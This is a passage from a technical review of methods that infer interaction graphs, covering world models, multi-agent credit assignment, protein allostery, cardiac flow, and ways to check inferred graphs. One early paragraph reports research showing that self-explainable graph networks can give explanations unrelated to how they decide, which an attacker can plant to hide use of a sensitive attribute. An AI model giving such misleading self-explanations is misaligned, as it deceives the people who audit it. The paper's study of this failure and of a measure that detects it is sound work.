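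In practice the two kinds of test may agree. On basketball data, Makansi and colleagues found only a minor difference between dropping a player and replacing them with a random player from another game. Neither test solves the two-pedestrian problem, which also applies to redundant edges. A complete check would try every combination of edges, about a million for the 20 edges among five particles. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls the general problem inherently intractable.

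Some graph networks that classify their inputs are "self-explainable", meaning that they select part of the input graph as the explanation for their own answer, much as NRI infers a graph for its own decoder. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that many such networks can classify as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers. Most measures of fidelity can miss this failure, which can arise in ordinary training or be planted by an attacker to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper proposes a new measure that catches both cases. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had earlier found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can do well on one measure of fidelity and badly on another, so calling a graph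 faithful means little without specifying the measure.

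## What have inferred graphs revealed in world models, multi-agent systems and biology?

Most of the evidence so far, from springs to the Netsim brain scans, comes from systems whose true graph was already known. People who apply these methods to video, teams of learning agents or proteins usually hope to learn something new from the graph, so they need another way to confirm what they find.

### Objects from pixels

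A world model is a learned dynamics model of a whole scene, which a robot or a game-playing program can use to plan. Its input is often video, which consists of pixels rather than entities, so another component must first divide each frame into objects that can serve as the graph's nodes.

Mistakes at this stage cause errors in the graph. If the component merges two balls into one entity, no edge can join them. If it misplaces a ball by a few pixels in one frame, the ball seems to speed up and slow down again, and a model that explains motion by forces may add an edge to account for it.

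### SPARTAN: a new graph at every step

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, avoid extraction errors in two simulated games by giving the model the true outline of every object. One is a version of Pong, and the other, CREATE, is a two-dimensional world of balls, ladders, walls and cannons. A third test uses the Waymo traffic recordings, where the entities are vehicles and lane markings and the task is to predict one car's path.

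SPARTAN infers a separate graph for each time step. Two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table have no edge between them, but gain one just before they collide. A single graph for a whole game would be nearly useless, because any two objects might collide eventually, so almost every pair would need an edge.

SPARTAN is a transformer, and ordinary attention weights never reach zero. Lei and colleagues therefore add a gate to each ordered pair:

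$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ come from the current states of objects i and j. If $A_{ij}$ is 1, information can pass from j to i, and if it is 0, j's contribution disappears. (The printed formula leaves closed-off objects in the denominator that normalises the weights, which would still give them a slight effect. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), which adapts the gates to networks that choose actions, describes them as acting before normalisation, and this removes the leak.)

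A transformer has several layers, so information can also travel indirectly, for instance from the ball to the paddle in one layer and from the paddle to the score in the next. SPARTAN keeps track of such routes with a path matrix:

$$\bar A = (A^{(L)} + I)\cdots(A^{(2)} + I)(A^{(1)} + I)$$

Each entry $\bar A_{ij}$ counts the routes from j to i through all L layers. The identity matrices $I$ represent each object carrying its own state forward from layer to layer. An entry of zero means no route exists, so the reported graph includes indirect influence within a single prediction, which a graph read from one layer would miss.

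Training reduces the expected number of routes while holding the prediction error to the level of a fully connected model.

The table compares the graphs by structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that differ from the reference graph.

| | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer, attention above a threshold | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
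| One fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

The ordinary transformer predicted almost as well as SPARTAN in Pong and slightly better in traffic, so the difference in their graphs comes from SPARTAN's gates and penalty rather than from better forecasts. The graph comparison also gave the transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues used the reference graph to choose its threshold.

Removing objects that the reference graph doesn't list as causes tests whether a model relies on them. In the traffic experiments, this changed the ordinary transformer's error by about 33% and SPARTAN's by less than 22%.

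In Pong, the graph shows that the paddles follow the ball, which is already known from the rules. The graphs reveal more about the models. For example, the ordinary transformer's graph had an edge from the score to the ball. In traffic, SPARTAN used vehicles far ahead in neighbouring lanes and ignored closer oncoming ones, much as human labellers did. But because those labels are subjective and SPARTAN's graph still differed from them by nearly seven edges per scene, the graph helps us understand the model rather than traffic.

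The graph can also show where the rules have changed. Lei and colleagues trained SPARTAN on altered versions of each game, such as one in which the ball slows down in mid-court. An extra entity represents the alteration, and its edges point to the objects that behave differently. Given five unlabelled recordings of a familiar alteration, SPARTAN often predicted as well as it did with the label. A new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, might not fit anything it had learned. Lei and colleagues do not claim that these state-dependent graphs are identifiable.

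### FORCE: editing a relation

*FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026) extracts the objects from raw video. Its simulated scenes contain four objects in a box, with springs between two of the six pairs. Slot attention assigns each part of the image to one of five competing vectors, called slots, and each slot tends to represent one object or the background. The centre of a slot's region gives the object's position, and the apparent motion of the pixels there gives its velocity. The slots didn't separate discs that differed only in colour, so Sood and Lee gave each object its own shape.

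FORCE has no list of edge types. It reads 16 frames and computes eight numbers for each pair, then reduces them to two coefficients that set a force:

$$f_{ij} = (\alpha_{ij}\, d_{ij} - \beta_{ij})\,\hat u_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the current distance between the objects and $\hat u_{ij}$ is the direction from i to j. A spring with stiffness 10 and natural length 0.41 has $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4.1$. When its ends are 0.5 apart, it pulls them together with a force of 0.9.

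The coefficients stay fixed while FORCE predicts the future, so a user can edit them and see how the prediction changes. Setting both to zero removes the spring, and adding 0.5 to $\beta$ lengthens this spring by 0.05. A user can also transfer a natural length from one pair to another, or add a spring by copying both coefficients to an unconnected pair. A gate like SPARTAN's would suit collisions better, but SPARTAN recomputes it at every step, so an edit to it wouldn't last. When Sood and Lee recomputed the relation at every step in their own model, the score for removing a spring fell from 0.20 to 0.04, because the relation drifted back to its unedited value.

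They scored an edit by making the same edit in the simulator and comparing the directions in which each object's final position shifted. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Edit | FORCE from video | Guess without a model | FORCE from exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Change its natural length | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Transfer a natural length | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
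| Introduce a spring | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

On a separate set of clips held back until the end, the scores from video were between 0.19 and 0.37. The guess pushes the two objects in the direction that the edit would plausibly move them. For a change of length, the guess achieves most of FORCE's score, so that result is little evidence about the inferred relation. The other edits depend on the inferred relation, and editing the wrong pair brought every score close to zero.

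The same design does far better with exact positions, so most of the shortfall comes from locating the objects. Sood and Lee added random errors to exact positions and found a sharp limit at about 1.7 pixels. With larger errors, FORCE predicted worse than a rule that assumes the objects move freely, and its AUROC for finding the springs fell from 0.955 to 0.564. They compare this limit with the slots' average error of 3.8 pixels.

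The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because FORCE still finds the springs from video with an AUROC of 0.81. Slot errors must therefore do less damage than random errors of the same size. For instance, a slot whose centre is off by a similar amount in every frame would distort the motion very little. The main difficulty seems to be velocity. Once FORCE had the correct pairs, supplying the true starting velocities raised the removal score from 0.25 to 0.38, but adding the true positions lowered it slightly.

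FORCE doesn't discover the graph any better than a simple rule. A spring keeps its two objects near its natural length, so the rule ranks pairs by how close their average distance is to the typical distance. It had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.812 for FORCE on the same clips, so Sood and Lee don't claim to discover relations from video. Unlike the rule, FORCE can predict what would happen without a spring, but it has a good deal of physics built in. Its force formula suits springs, and it uses the simulator's own update rule.

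A separate image generator turns the edited futures into video for illustration only, and every score is computed from predicted positions. The method lets a person test "what if" changes in the model and compare its predictions with a simulator's. It revealed no new facts about springs, and it doesn't yet cover brief contacts such as collisions.

### Which agent earned the reward?

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error and share one reward. For example, if two of four agents catch a prey, all four are rewarded, so some may learn to do nothing. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) uses ACD to find these lazy agents.

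Pina and colleagues apply ACD to teams of agents. The entities are time series, one for each agent's observations and one for the team's reward. They train ACD on successful episodes, infer one graph per episode, and use only the edges that lead into the reward. During later training, an agent without such an edge gets no share of the reward.

The researchers had no true graph to compare against, so they wrote rules to stand in for one. In the hunting game, an agent deserves credit for a team reward if it had a prey in view one step earlier. The table shows how often ACD's output matched such rules.

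| Game | Agreement | False edges | Missed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Felling trees | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, three against three | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, five against five | 87% | 12% | 1% |

These percentages can't show how well ACD distinguishes contributors from bystanders. In the hunting game, a program that always predicted an edge would get the 3% of missed edges right and lose only the cases where ACD correctly predicted no edge. Pina and colleagues don't report how many of those cases there were. If those cases made up less than 3% of the total, the program would have agreed with the rules more often than ACD did.

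The behaviour of the trained agents is better evidence. If ACD always predicted an edge, every agent would keep the full reward, which is the same as ordinary independent training. In the five-against-five battle, only two agents fired at the enemy after ordinary training, but all five did after training with ACD's edges. ACD must therefore have withheld the reward often enough to change what the agents learned.

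It is less certain that the method withheld the reward from the right agents. An agent that only watches two teammates catch a prey also satisfies the hunting rule. The series contain each agent's observations but not its actions, so an edge may only mean that the agent was nearby. ACD also infers one graph for a whole episode, so an agent that helped once and then idled could keep its credit. Testing whether an agent contributed would require replacing its actions and checking whether the team still earned the reward.

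ACD's inferences were inaccurate when it received only one agent's observations, so it needs the whole team's. It helped the agents learn, but the researchers learned little about the games from it, because they could check its inferred edges only against rules they had written themselves.

### Long-range effects in proteins

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, called residues. A molecule that binds to one part of a protein can change the behaviour of a distant part, an effect called allostery. Biologists want to trace which residues pass the effect on, partly because drugs could then target them.

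Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural relational inference to learn long-range allosteric interactions in proteins*, applied NRI to molecular dynamics simulations, which compute how a protein's atoms move. Each residue is an entity with three position and three velocity coordinates. They trained a separate model on each simulated form of a protein and set the prior probability of "no edge" to 0.91, as Kipf and colleagues had for walking data. They then searched the inferred edges for the shortest paths from the site of binding or mutation to the site that carries out the protein's function.

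One of the proteins, Pin1, has a binding region and a separate catalytic region, which speeds up a chemical reaction. When a certain molecule was attached to the binding region, the graph contained paths from that region to the catalytic loop in the other. Without the molecule, the paths did not reach the loop. The mutation I28A also broke the paths, which fits laboratory evidence that it weakens the contact between the two regions.

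In SOD1, an enzyme linked to the nerve disease ALS, a disease mutation changed the route so it no longer passed through the long loop that helps hold zinc in place. In MEK1, which takes part in cell growth, the activated forms had many edges between regions and the inactive forms had few.

#### Do the paths match experiments?

Zhu and colleagues compared the paths with published findings for all three proteins. Some of Pin1's paths pass through T29 and C113, residues where mutations are known to affect its activity. NRI also found connections that three older methods missed in two of Pin1's helices, where mutations can also reduce activity. These matches are encouraging, but Zhu and colleagues didn't calculate how many known sites a random path through such a small protein would hit, or make new mutations to test a predicted path.

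Their best quantitative evidence comes from 23 mutants of Pin1 whose stability had been measured in the laboratory. They simulated each mutant, trained NRI on the result, and turned the change in its edges into a score. The scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured changes in stability, compared with 0.19 for an older network method and −0.09 for the potential energy from the simulation. (The paper labels these figures R², but one of them is negative and the p-values fit ordinary correlations.)

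The edges evidently contain information about the protein. But the score relates to stability rather than allostery, and it probably depends mainly on nearby pairs of residues because it uses a distance threshold of 12 or 15 ångströms. It therefore supports the long paths only indirectly.

Zhu and colleagues also report that NRI detected the link to Pin1's catalytic loop early. Its edges there were already strong after 50 nanoseconds of simulation, before the two regions closed together at about 108 nanoseconds, while two older measures needed 100 and 200 nanoseconds. However, the total weight of a residue's edges had an average correlation of more than 0.7 with how far that residue had shifted. Part of the early signal may therefore reflect the loop starting to move, which one can measure without a graph.

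#### What a path means

In these simulations, successive inputs to NRI are several nanoseconds apart, while neighbouring atoms affect each other thousands of times faster. The edges therefore include indirect influence, as they would for any chain of influence recorded this coarsely. *Evolutionary and dynamic constraints converge on a conserved coupling sector*, a 2026 study of heat-tolerant enzymes, describes this as an advantage because NRI can then capture "both direct and indirect couplings". This helps to show whether two distant sites are coupled, but it makes the route between them harder to trace, since a shortest path may skip the residues that pass the effect on.

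The edges also vary with the choice of data. Zhu and colleagues got different edges when they sampled the same simulation more or less often, particularly with few samples. When they repeated each simulation twice, the main routes remained but individual edges changed, most of all in MEK1. *Carba-NAD binding activates SIR2 by reshaping conformational plasticity*, also from 2026, deals with this by averaging the graphs from three independent simulations of each form of the protein.

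Protein size is a further obstacle. *Using deep learning and molecular dynamics simulations to unravel the regulation mechanism* examines an enzyme with 1,332 residues, but the software that Zhu and colleagues released handles at most 150. The study therefore kept only every tenth residue, 134 in total, which made the omitted residues potential hidden confounders.

*Conformational Remodeling and Allosteric Regulation Underlying EGFR Mutant-Induced Activation* later applied NRI to a protein that is often mutated in cancer. *Agonist Binding Reshapes the Kinetic Landscape and Allosteric Communication of APLNR* used it to study how a drug-like molecule changes communication within a cell receptor. The second study reduced about 600,000 simulation frames to 5,000 before training.

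Of the uses described here, the work on proteins has come closest to adding to scientific knowledge. The graph suggests specific residues that a laboratory could mutate. Until someone runs that experiment, a path in the graph is a hypothesis about the mechanism that fits known results.

### Entities that appear and vanish

Standard NRI requires every entity to be present from the first frame to the last. The residues of a protein meet this requirement, but the entities in many other systems don't. A swirl of blood in the heart, for example, forms, drifts and breaks up, after which it has no path to reconstruct. This differs from the problem in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, where a hidden agent still exists and has a path to reconstruct.

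Patel, Grujic and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements*, adapt NRI to such swirls, or vortices. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that their model, like earlier ones, assumes the same agents are present throughout a trajectory. Patel, Grujic and colleagues present this need for permanent entities as a finding from reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues ran no reinforcement-learning experiments.

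Patel and colleagues detect the vortices in each frame and link those that overlap from one frame to the next. Each vortex has a position, radius, strength and direction of rotation, plus a number $e_i^t$ that is 1 while it exists and 0 otherwise. When it doesn't exist, zeros fill its other entries. The training loss for vortex i at time t has the form

$$e_i^t\;\ell(x_i^t, \hat x_i^t) \;+\; \mathrm{BCE}(\hat e_i^t, e_i^t)$$

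where $\ell$ is the error in predicting its state and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions about whether it exists. The multiplication by $e_i^t$ means that nobody penalises the model for misplacing a vortex that isn't there.

An edge means that one vortex influences another. Patel and colleagues allow edges only from earlier vortices to later ones, to keep the order of events consistent. But two vortices that exist at the same time can push each other, whichever formed first. The model therefore assumes the direction of each edge, and the graph is not evidence for it.

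#### The graph and the disease

They applied the method to simulations of a narrowed aorta and of bulging arteries in the brain, and to ultrasound scans of a sheep's heart kept working outside the body with the help of a pump. They summarised each graph by its entropy, which is high when the encoder is unsure about the edges. Entropy rose as the aorta narrowed, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between entropy and the remaining radius. It fell as the bulges grew (−0.91) and as the pump did more of the heart's work (−0.94).

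These correlations are much less impressive than they look, because the model receives the severity as an input. The encoder multiplies its logits by a number computed from the severity, and this alone can change the entropy. Suppose the logits for "no interaction" and "interaction" differ by 1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58. If a different severity doubles the logits, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12 and the entropy falls to 0.37, even though the blood flow hasn't changed.

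Patel and colleagues tested the model without this input. For the aorta, the correlation changed sign, to 0.52, and was no longer statistically significant. For the bulging arteries it was 0.02, and none of the five training runs gave a significant result. The method therefore can't diagnose how severe a case is, because it finds the pattern only when it is given the severity as input.

They argue that the severity input doesn't determine the result by itself, and they have some evidence. When they supplied the width of a bulge's neck instead of its volume, entropy did not track the width, although the mechanism was the same. When they supplied volume, entropy also correlated with the bulge's height and diameter, but both are related to volume.

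In another check, Patel and colleagues changed the severity by 10 points while leaving the flow alone. Entropy changed most for severe narrowing and hardly at all for mild cases. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't apply a fixed rule from severity to entropy. It also confirms that, in severe cases, changing the severity value can change the entropy even when the blood flow stays the same.

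The data are also limited, as the aorta model trained on 40 simulations and all 26 ultrasound scans came from one heart. Patel and colleagues attribute the trends to known features of blood flow, such as the more complex secondary swirls that a narrower vessel produces, but they didn't test whether any particular pair of vortices interacts. The adapted model reproduced the aortic vortices somewhat better than standard NRI, but its graphs haven't yet added to what is known about the disease.

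## How can an inferred graph be checked before anyone relies on it?

Someone who infers a graph for a new protein or a newly recorded group of neurons can't compute its AUROC, because that requires the true graph. Good forecasts don't show that the graph is right either, since MTGNN made the best forecasts in its comparison even though its graph was no better than chance. Several other checks can expose an unreliable graph, but passing them doesn't prove the graph right.

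Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study a claim that goes further than an ordinary edge: that one variable changes the strength of another's effect. For example, nitrogen dioxide may affect ozone more strongly on hot days, which makes temperature a modulator of the edge from nitrogen dioxide to ozone. Their model, G-NAVAR, predicts each series by adding up contributions from the other series, after multiplying each contribution by a set of gates:

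$$\hat x_j^{t+1} = \beta_j + \sum_i f_{ij}(x_i^{\text{past}}) \prod_k g_{ijk}(x_k^{\text{past}})$$

Here $f_{ij}$ turns the recent past of series i into its basic effect on series j. The gate $g_{ijk}$ scales that effect up or down according to the recent past of series k. Gates are always positive and average 1, so k doesn't modulate the edge if its gate stays at 1.

### Modulators that move together

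Suppose temperature and sunshine always rise and fall together, so that after rescaling both equal x at every moment. If their gates are proportional to $e^{ax}$ and $e^{bx}$, only the product affects the prediction:

$$e^{ax} \cdot e^{bx} = e^{(a+b)x}$$

With a = 1 and b = 0, only temperature modulates. With a = 0 and b = 1, only sunshine does, and with a = 3 and b = −2 the two have opposing effects. All three versions fit the recording equally well. A longer recording doesn't help while temperature and sunshine keep moving together, because it never includes a hot, dull day. The choice between the versions still matters because they make different predictions for such a day.

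Kuskova and colleagues point out that this problem comes from the recordings rather than the model, so it also applies to NRI and attention weights. For instance, if two particles moved identically throughout a recording, NRI couldn't determine which of them was pulling a third.

They also prove that unlimited data from a system G-NAVAR can represent exactly would uniquely determine the modulators, gates and basic effects under two main conditions. Every combination of values within the variables' ranges must be possible, and no two edges may be able to account for the same variation in the target. An extension allows several edges to share a modulator, but it doesn't allow a variable to both have its own effect on the target and modulate another edge. This is a serious restriction in practice, because a variable such as temperature could easily do both.

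### Effective rank

Real variables rarely move together perfectly, so Kuskova and colleagues measure how close they come. They take the recent values of all the candidate modulators and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along each independent direction in the data. The effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

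The covariance matrix of two uncorrelated variables with variance 1 has eigenvalues (1, 1), so the effective rank is 4/2 = 2. If their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are (1.9, 0.1) and the effective rank is 4/3.62, or about 1.1, so the two variables provide little more variety than one. A researcher can compute the effective rank before training any model.

Kuskova and colleagues tested G-NAVAR on a simulated system of five series with two true modulators. When the modulators were independent, it found both in 0 of 5 runs with 1,000 time steps, 4 of 5 with 5,000, and all 5 with 25,000 or more. When they kept 25,000 steps but made the modulators increasingly correlated, recovery became erratic and fell to 0 of 10 runs at a correlation of 0.99. More data might help at 0.99, because the modulators still differ slightly, but no amount would help at a correlation of exactly 1.

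Effective rank also falls when each series changes slowly, which is a different problem. In the simulation, G-NAVAR used the last two values of each modulator, so the maximum was 4. Suppose each series has correlation $\varphi$ with its own previous value, and the two series have correlation $\rho$ with each other. For simple series of the kind in the simulation, the effective rank is then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4}{(1+\varphi^2)(1+\rho^2)}$$

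Two independent but slow series with $\varphi = 0.8$ score 2.4, the same as two series with no persistence and a correlation of 0.8. It is hard to tell which series is the modulator only in the second pair. Persistence probably explains why the independent modulators in the simulation scored 3.00 instead of 4. A sensible benchmark would be the effective rank after shifting the series in time relative to one another, which keeps their persistence but breaks the link between them.

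A high effective rank isn't a guarantee either, because covariance measures only linear relationships. If one variable is the square of another that is distributed symmetrically around zero, the two are uncorrelated, yet most combinations of their values never occur.

### Three real datasets

Kuskova and colleagues combined effective rank with a second check, in which they trained the model twice with different random seeds and compared the results. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

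| | Beijing air (ozone) | Development indicators | Stock-market volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.47 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Do two seeds give the same top modulator? | Yes | No | 44% of the time |
| Top modulator | Temperature at all four sites | Investment or trade openness | Differs between markets |

At all four Beijing sites, temperature was the top modulator of the edge from nitrogen dioxide to ozone, as the chemistry would suggest. Its score was 2 to 59 times the runner-up's. This is encouraging, but the sites share much of their weather, so they aren't four independent tests. Ozone formation also depends on sunlight, which the dataset doesn't include, so temperature's score could partly reflect the effect of sunlight. Neither check can detect a modulator missing from the data.

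In a second Beijing test, Kuskova and colleagues examined whether wind speed modulates the link between fine and coarser particles. Effective rank was about 3 or lower, and wind speed never came first. They count this as a failure to recover the modulator, but the true modulator is unknown. Dew point came first at three of the four sites and may be the true modulator there.

On the development data, the paper tests whether investment changes the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth. The model selected investment with one seed and trade openness with the other, and it predicted slightly worse than a version without gates. The paper presents this as a case where the data vary richly but the result is still unstable. However, it reports an effective rank of 4.47 out of a maximum of 4, which is impossible, so it is hard to assess whether the data do vary richly.

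The volatility data failed the rank test for all four markets examined because stock markets move together so closely. Two runs with different seeds usually ranked different modulators first, even though the top modulator in each run led the second by a factor of 1.9 to 5.8. A large lead in one run is therefore no evidence that another run would rank the same modulator first.

### What agreement between runs can show

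If runs with different seeds infer different graphs, that is strong evidence against relying on any one of them. Agreement is only weak evidence in a graph's favour, because runs can agree by chance. If two modulators fit equally well and each run picks one at random, two runs will agree half the time, and five runs will all agree one time in sixteen. More runs therefore help, unless something in the training favours the same modulator every time.

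All the runs also share the same recordings and the same kind of model, so they can agree on a false edge. A hidden confounder can produce that edge with every seed, and so can a model limited to pairwise interactions when the real effect involves three variables. NOGI's runs on springs agreed closely on a poor graph when the penalty was largest.

Disagreement between training runs also does not prove that the recordings lack the information needed to infer the graph. In one of Kuskova and colleagues' simulated comparisons, the same seed failed with 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 time steps, while the other four seeds succeeded every time. The data were adequate, and the runs with the failing seed had trained badly.

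Sun and colleagues trained NRI three times on each of their ten-entity systems. On springs with a random graph, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.21, large enough that one run could produce a useful graph and another a nearly worthless one. On oscillators the standard deviation was at most 0.03, but the AUROC was consistently close to chance.

Checking whether two runs infer the same graph requires comparing their edges as well as their accuracy scores. When edges are scarce, the share of pairs on which the runs agree can be misleadingly high. If two runs each infer six edges among 90 ordered pairs and have none in common, they still agree on 78 pairs, or 87%, because both leave those pairs empty. The overlap among the inferred edges, which is zero in this example, is the useful measure.

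Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, report this kind of overlap for real data. They trained a related model without gates five times on records from 113 countries, with 396 possible edges among measures such as literacy, civil society and democracy. They kept an edge only if removing it worsened the forecasts by more than an automatically chosen threshold. All five runs kept 49 edges, at least three kept 71, and at least one kept 92. The run used for the main graph kept 84 edges, 35 of which were missing from at least one other run.

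Coppedge and colleagues report how many of their five runs kept each main edge. The edge from civil society to democracy appeared in all five, the one from national income in four, and the one from nonviolent campaigns in three. They call that last edge provisional. They also warn that even an edge the forecasts depend on may reflect an unobserved confounder.

### Changing the history and the entities

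Another check changes the model's inputs, which stay the same when only the seed varies. Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, reruns a Granger-style method, controlling for more past states each time but still testing only for influences one step back. If the recent past already contains everything relevant, the graph should stop changing. If it keeps changing, the recorded states may be missing something that carries memory, such as a hidden driver or an influence with a longer delay.

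In simulations of ten series, the graph never changed when one past step was enough. When a persistent hidden series drove several of the others, the graph changed in all ten trials with one version of the method and in eight of ten with another, although the check doesn't reveal what is missing.

Controlling for one extra past step can also change the graph in a way that falsely suggests hidden memory. In recordings from four zebrafish larvae, with 25 neurons per fish, it produced a net loss of 8% to 27% of the edges. Adedayo then generated 200 artificial recordings per fish from a fitted model that needs only one past step, and their graphs generally changed even more. The real changes were therefore no larger than this model would produce. However, the fitted model left unexplained patterns in all four recordings, so the comparison doesn't rule out hidden memory.

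The check can miss a hidden driver that has no memory. In the earlier example with the hidden white noise U, the method would still infer the false edge from X to Y, no matter how much history it used.

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, run the method on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs are compatible. If the full graph gives entity 4 no edges, for example, leaving it out shouldn't change the rest of the graph. They prove that incompatible graphs can expose false causal claims, whether caused by violated assumptions or too little data. As with seeds, passing is necessary for a good result but doesn't guarantee one.

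### How much a recording can reveal

A recording may simply contain too little information about the graph. Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues (2025), in *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks*, turn this into a limit on every possible method. Let G be the true graph, X the recording and $\hat G$ the inferred graph. Then

$$I(G; \hat G) \le I(G; X)$$

where the mutual information I is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The method has only X to work with, so its output can't contain more information about G than X does. Dividing the limit by H(G), the entropy of the graph in bits, gives the reconstructability:

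$$\Psi = \frac{I(G; X)}{H(G)}$$

If a single possible connection has an even chance of existing, H(G) is one bit. If an instrument registers the connection 80% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, one reading gives a reconstructability of 0.28, and three independent readings give 0.59. If the instrument registered a connection equally often in both cases, reconstructability would be zero for any number of readings.

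Computing $\Psi$ requires the true process behind the data, which nobody knows for a real system. Murphy and colleagues therefore define a reconstruction index for whatever model the researcher has chosen:

$$\psi = \frac{\mathrm{KL}\big[P(G \mid x)\,\|\,P(G)\big]}{-\mathbb{E}_{P(G \mid x)}\big[\log P(G)\big]}$$

P(G) is the model's prior over graphs, and P(G | x) is its posterior given the recording x. The index is 0 if the recording leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if the posterior puts all the probability on one graph. For one edge with an even prior, a posterior probability of 0.88 gives an index of 0.47.

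If the model is right, the average index over many recordings approaches the reconstructability. But the index measures only how far a recording narrows the set of graphs that are plausible under the model, so it can be badly misleading if the model is wrong. Murphy and colleagues simulated spins with a coupling strength of 0.3, then reconstructed the graphs while assuming other strengths. As the assumed strength rose above 0.3, the index kept rising while the reconstructed graphs got worse.

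Researchers can compare several models by their evidence, the probability each model gives to the recording after averaging over all graphs. They take the index from the model with the highest evidence, then simulate new recordings from that model and check that these resemble the real one. This last step is necessary because even the model with the highest evidence may describe the recording poorly.

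Murphy and colleagues applied the procedure to 20 minutes of activity from 1,462 mouse neurons. The best model, which treats neural firing like the spread of a disease, had an index of about 67%. But its graph gave each neuron about 2.4 connections on average, while the estimate from anatomical data for part of the same region is about 79. The index therefore can't mean that the model recovered two-thirds of the real connections. The researchers present the example as an illustration and suggest that a better model might have a lower index.

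### Keeping several graphs

If the data leave several graphs plausible, a researcher can keep them all. *Resolving Structural Uncertainty in Stochastic Dynamical Systems via Ensemble-Based Bayesian Inference* (Zambelli, D'Andrea and De Domenico, 2026) samples many networks, drawing more probable ones more often. To predict the effect of silencing a node, it simulates the silencing in every sampled network and combines the results.

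In one simulated experiment, the ensemble's average predictions had a correlation of 0.983 with the true changes, compared with 0.800 for the single best network. The single network predicted that one node would fall by 0.13, but it fell by 1.01. The ensemble had given substantial probability to a large fall. When the data came from a different model of neural activity than the one used for inference, the ensemble still did better than the single network, but the correlations were only 0.47 and 0.31.

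More data can make such an ensemble worse. Zambelli and colleagues found that when the recorded states were too far apart, larger datasets produced more false edges. With little data the method found mainly the strongest true edges, but with a lot of data it added false ones to account for the errors in its own approximation.

Drawing many graphs from NRI's encoder is not equivalent to checking with an ensemble. In the earlier case where exactly one of A and B drives C, NRI's objective strongly favours one of the two edges, so nearly all the draws would contain that edge. A proper ensemble would split about evenly between A and B. Silencing A would then be a useful experiment, because it should affect C in only about half of the graphs.

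### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, and each can rule out something different.

1. Compute the effective rank of the recordings and compare it with the value for the same series shifted in time. A much lower value rules out reliably separating entities that move together, and more training won't help. The researcher needs recordings in which they move differently, or should treat them as one entity.
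2. Fit several models, simulate new recordings from the best one and compare them with the real data. This can rule out a model whose confidence in its graph means little because its dynamics are wrong.
3. Train the chosen model at least five times, count the links in each graph, and record how often each edge returns. This rules out relying on edges that depend on the seed.
4. Repeat the inference with more history and with some entities left out. Changes larger than chance would produce, or graphs that contradict one another, rule out taking the original graph at face value.
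5. Remove the surviving edges from the model one at a time. If a prediction doesn't change, that edge alone can't explain it.
6. Find an intervention for which the remaining graphs predict different results, and carry it out. This can rule out graphs that fit all the recordings equally well, including one with a false edge created by a hidden driver without memory.
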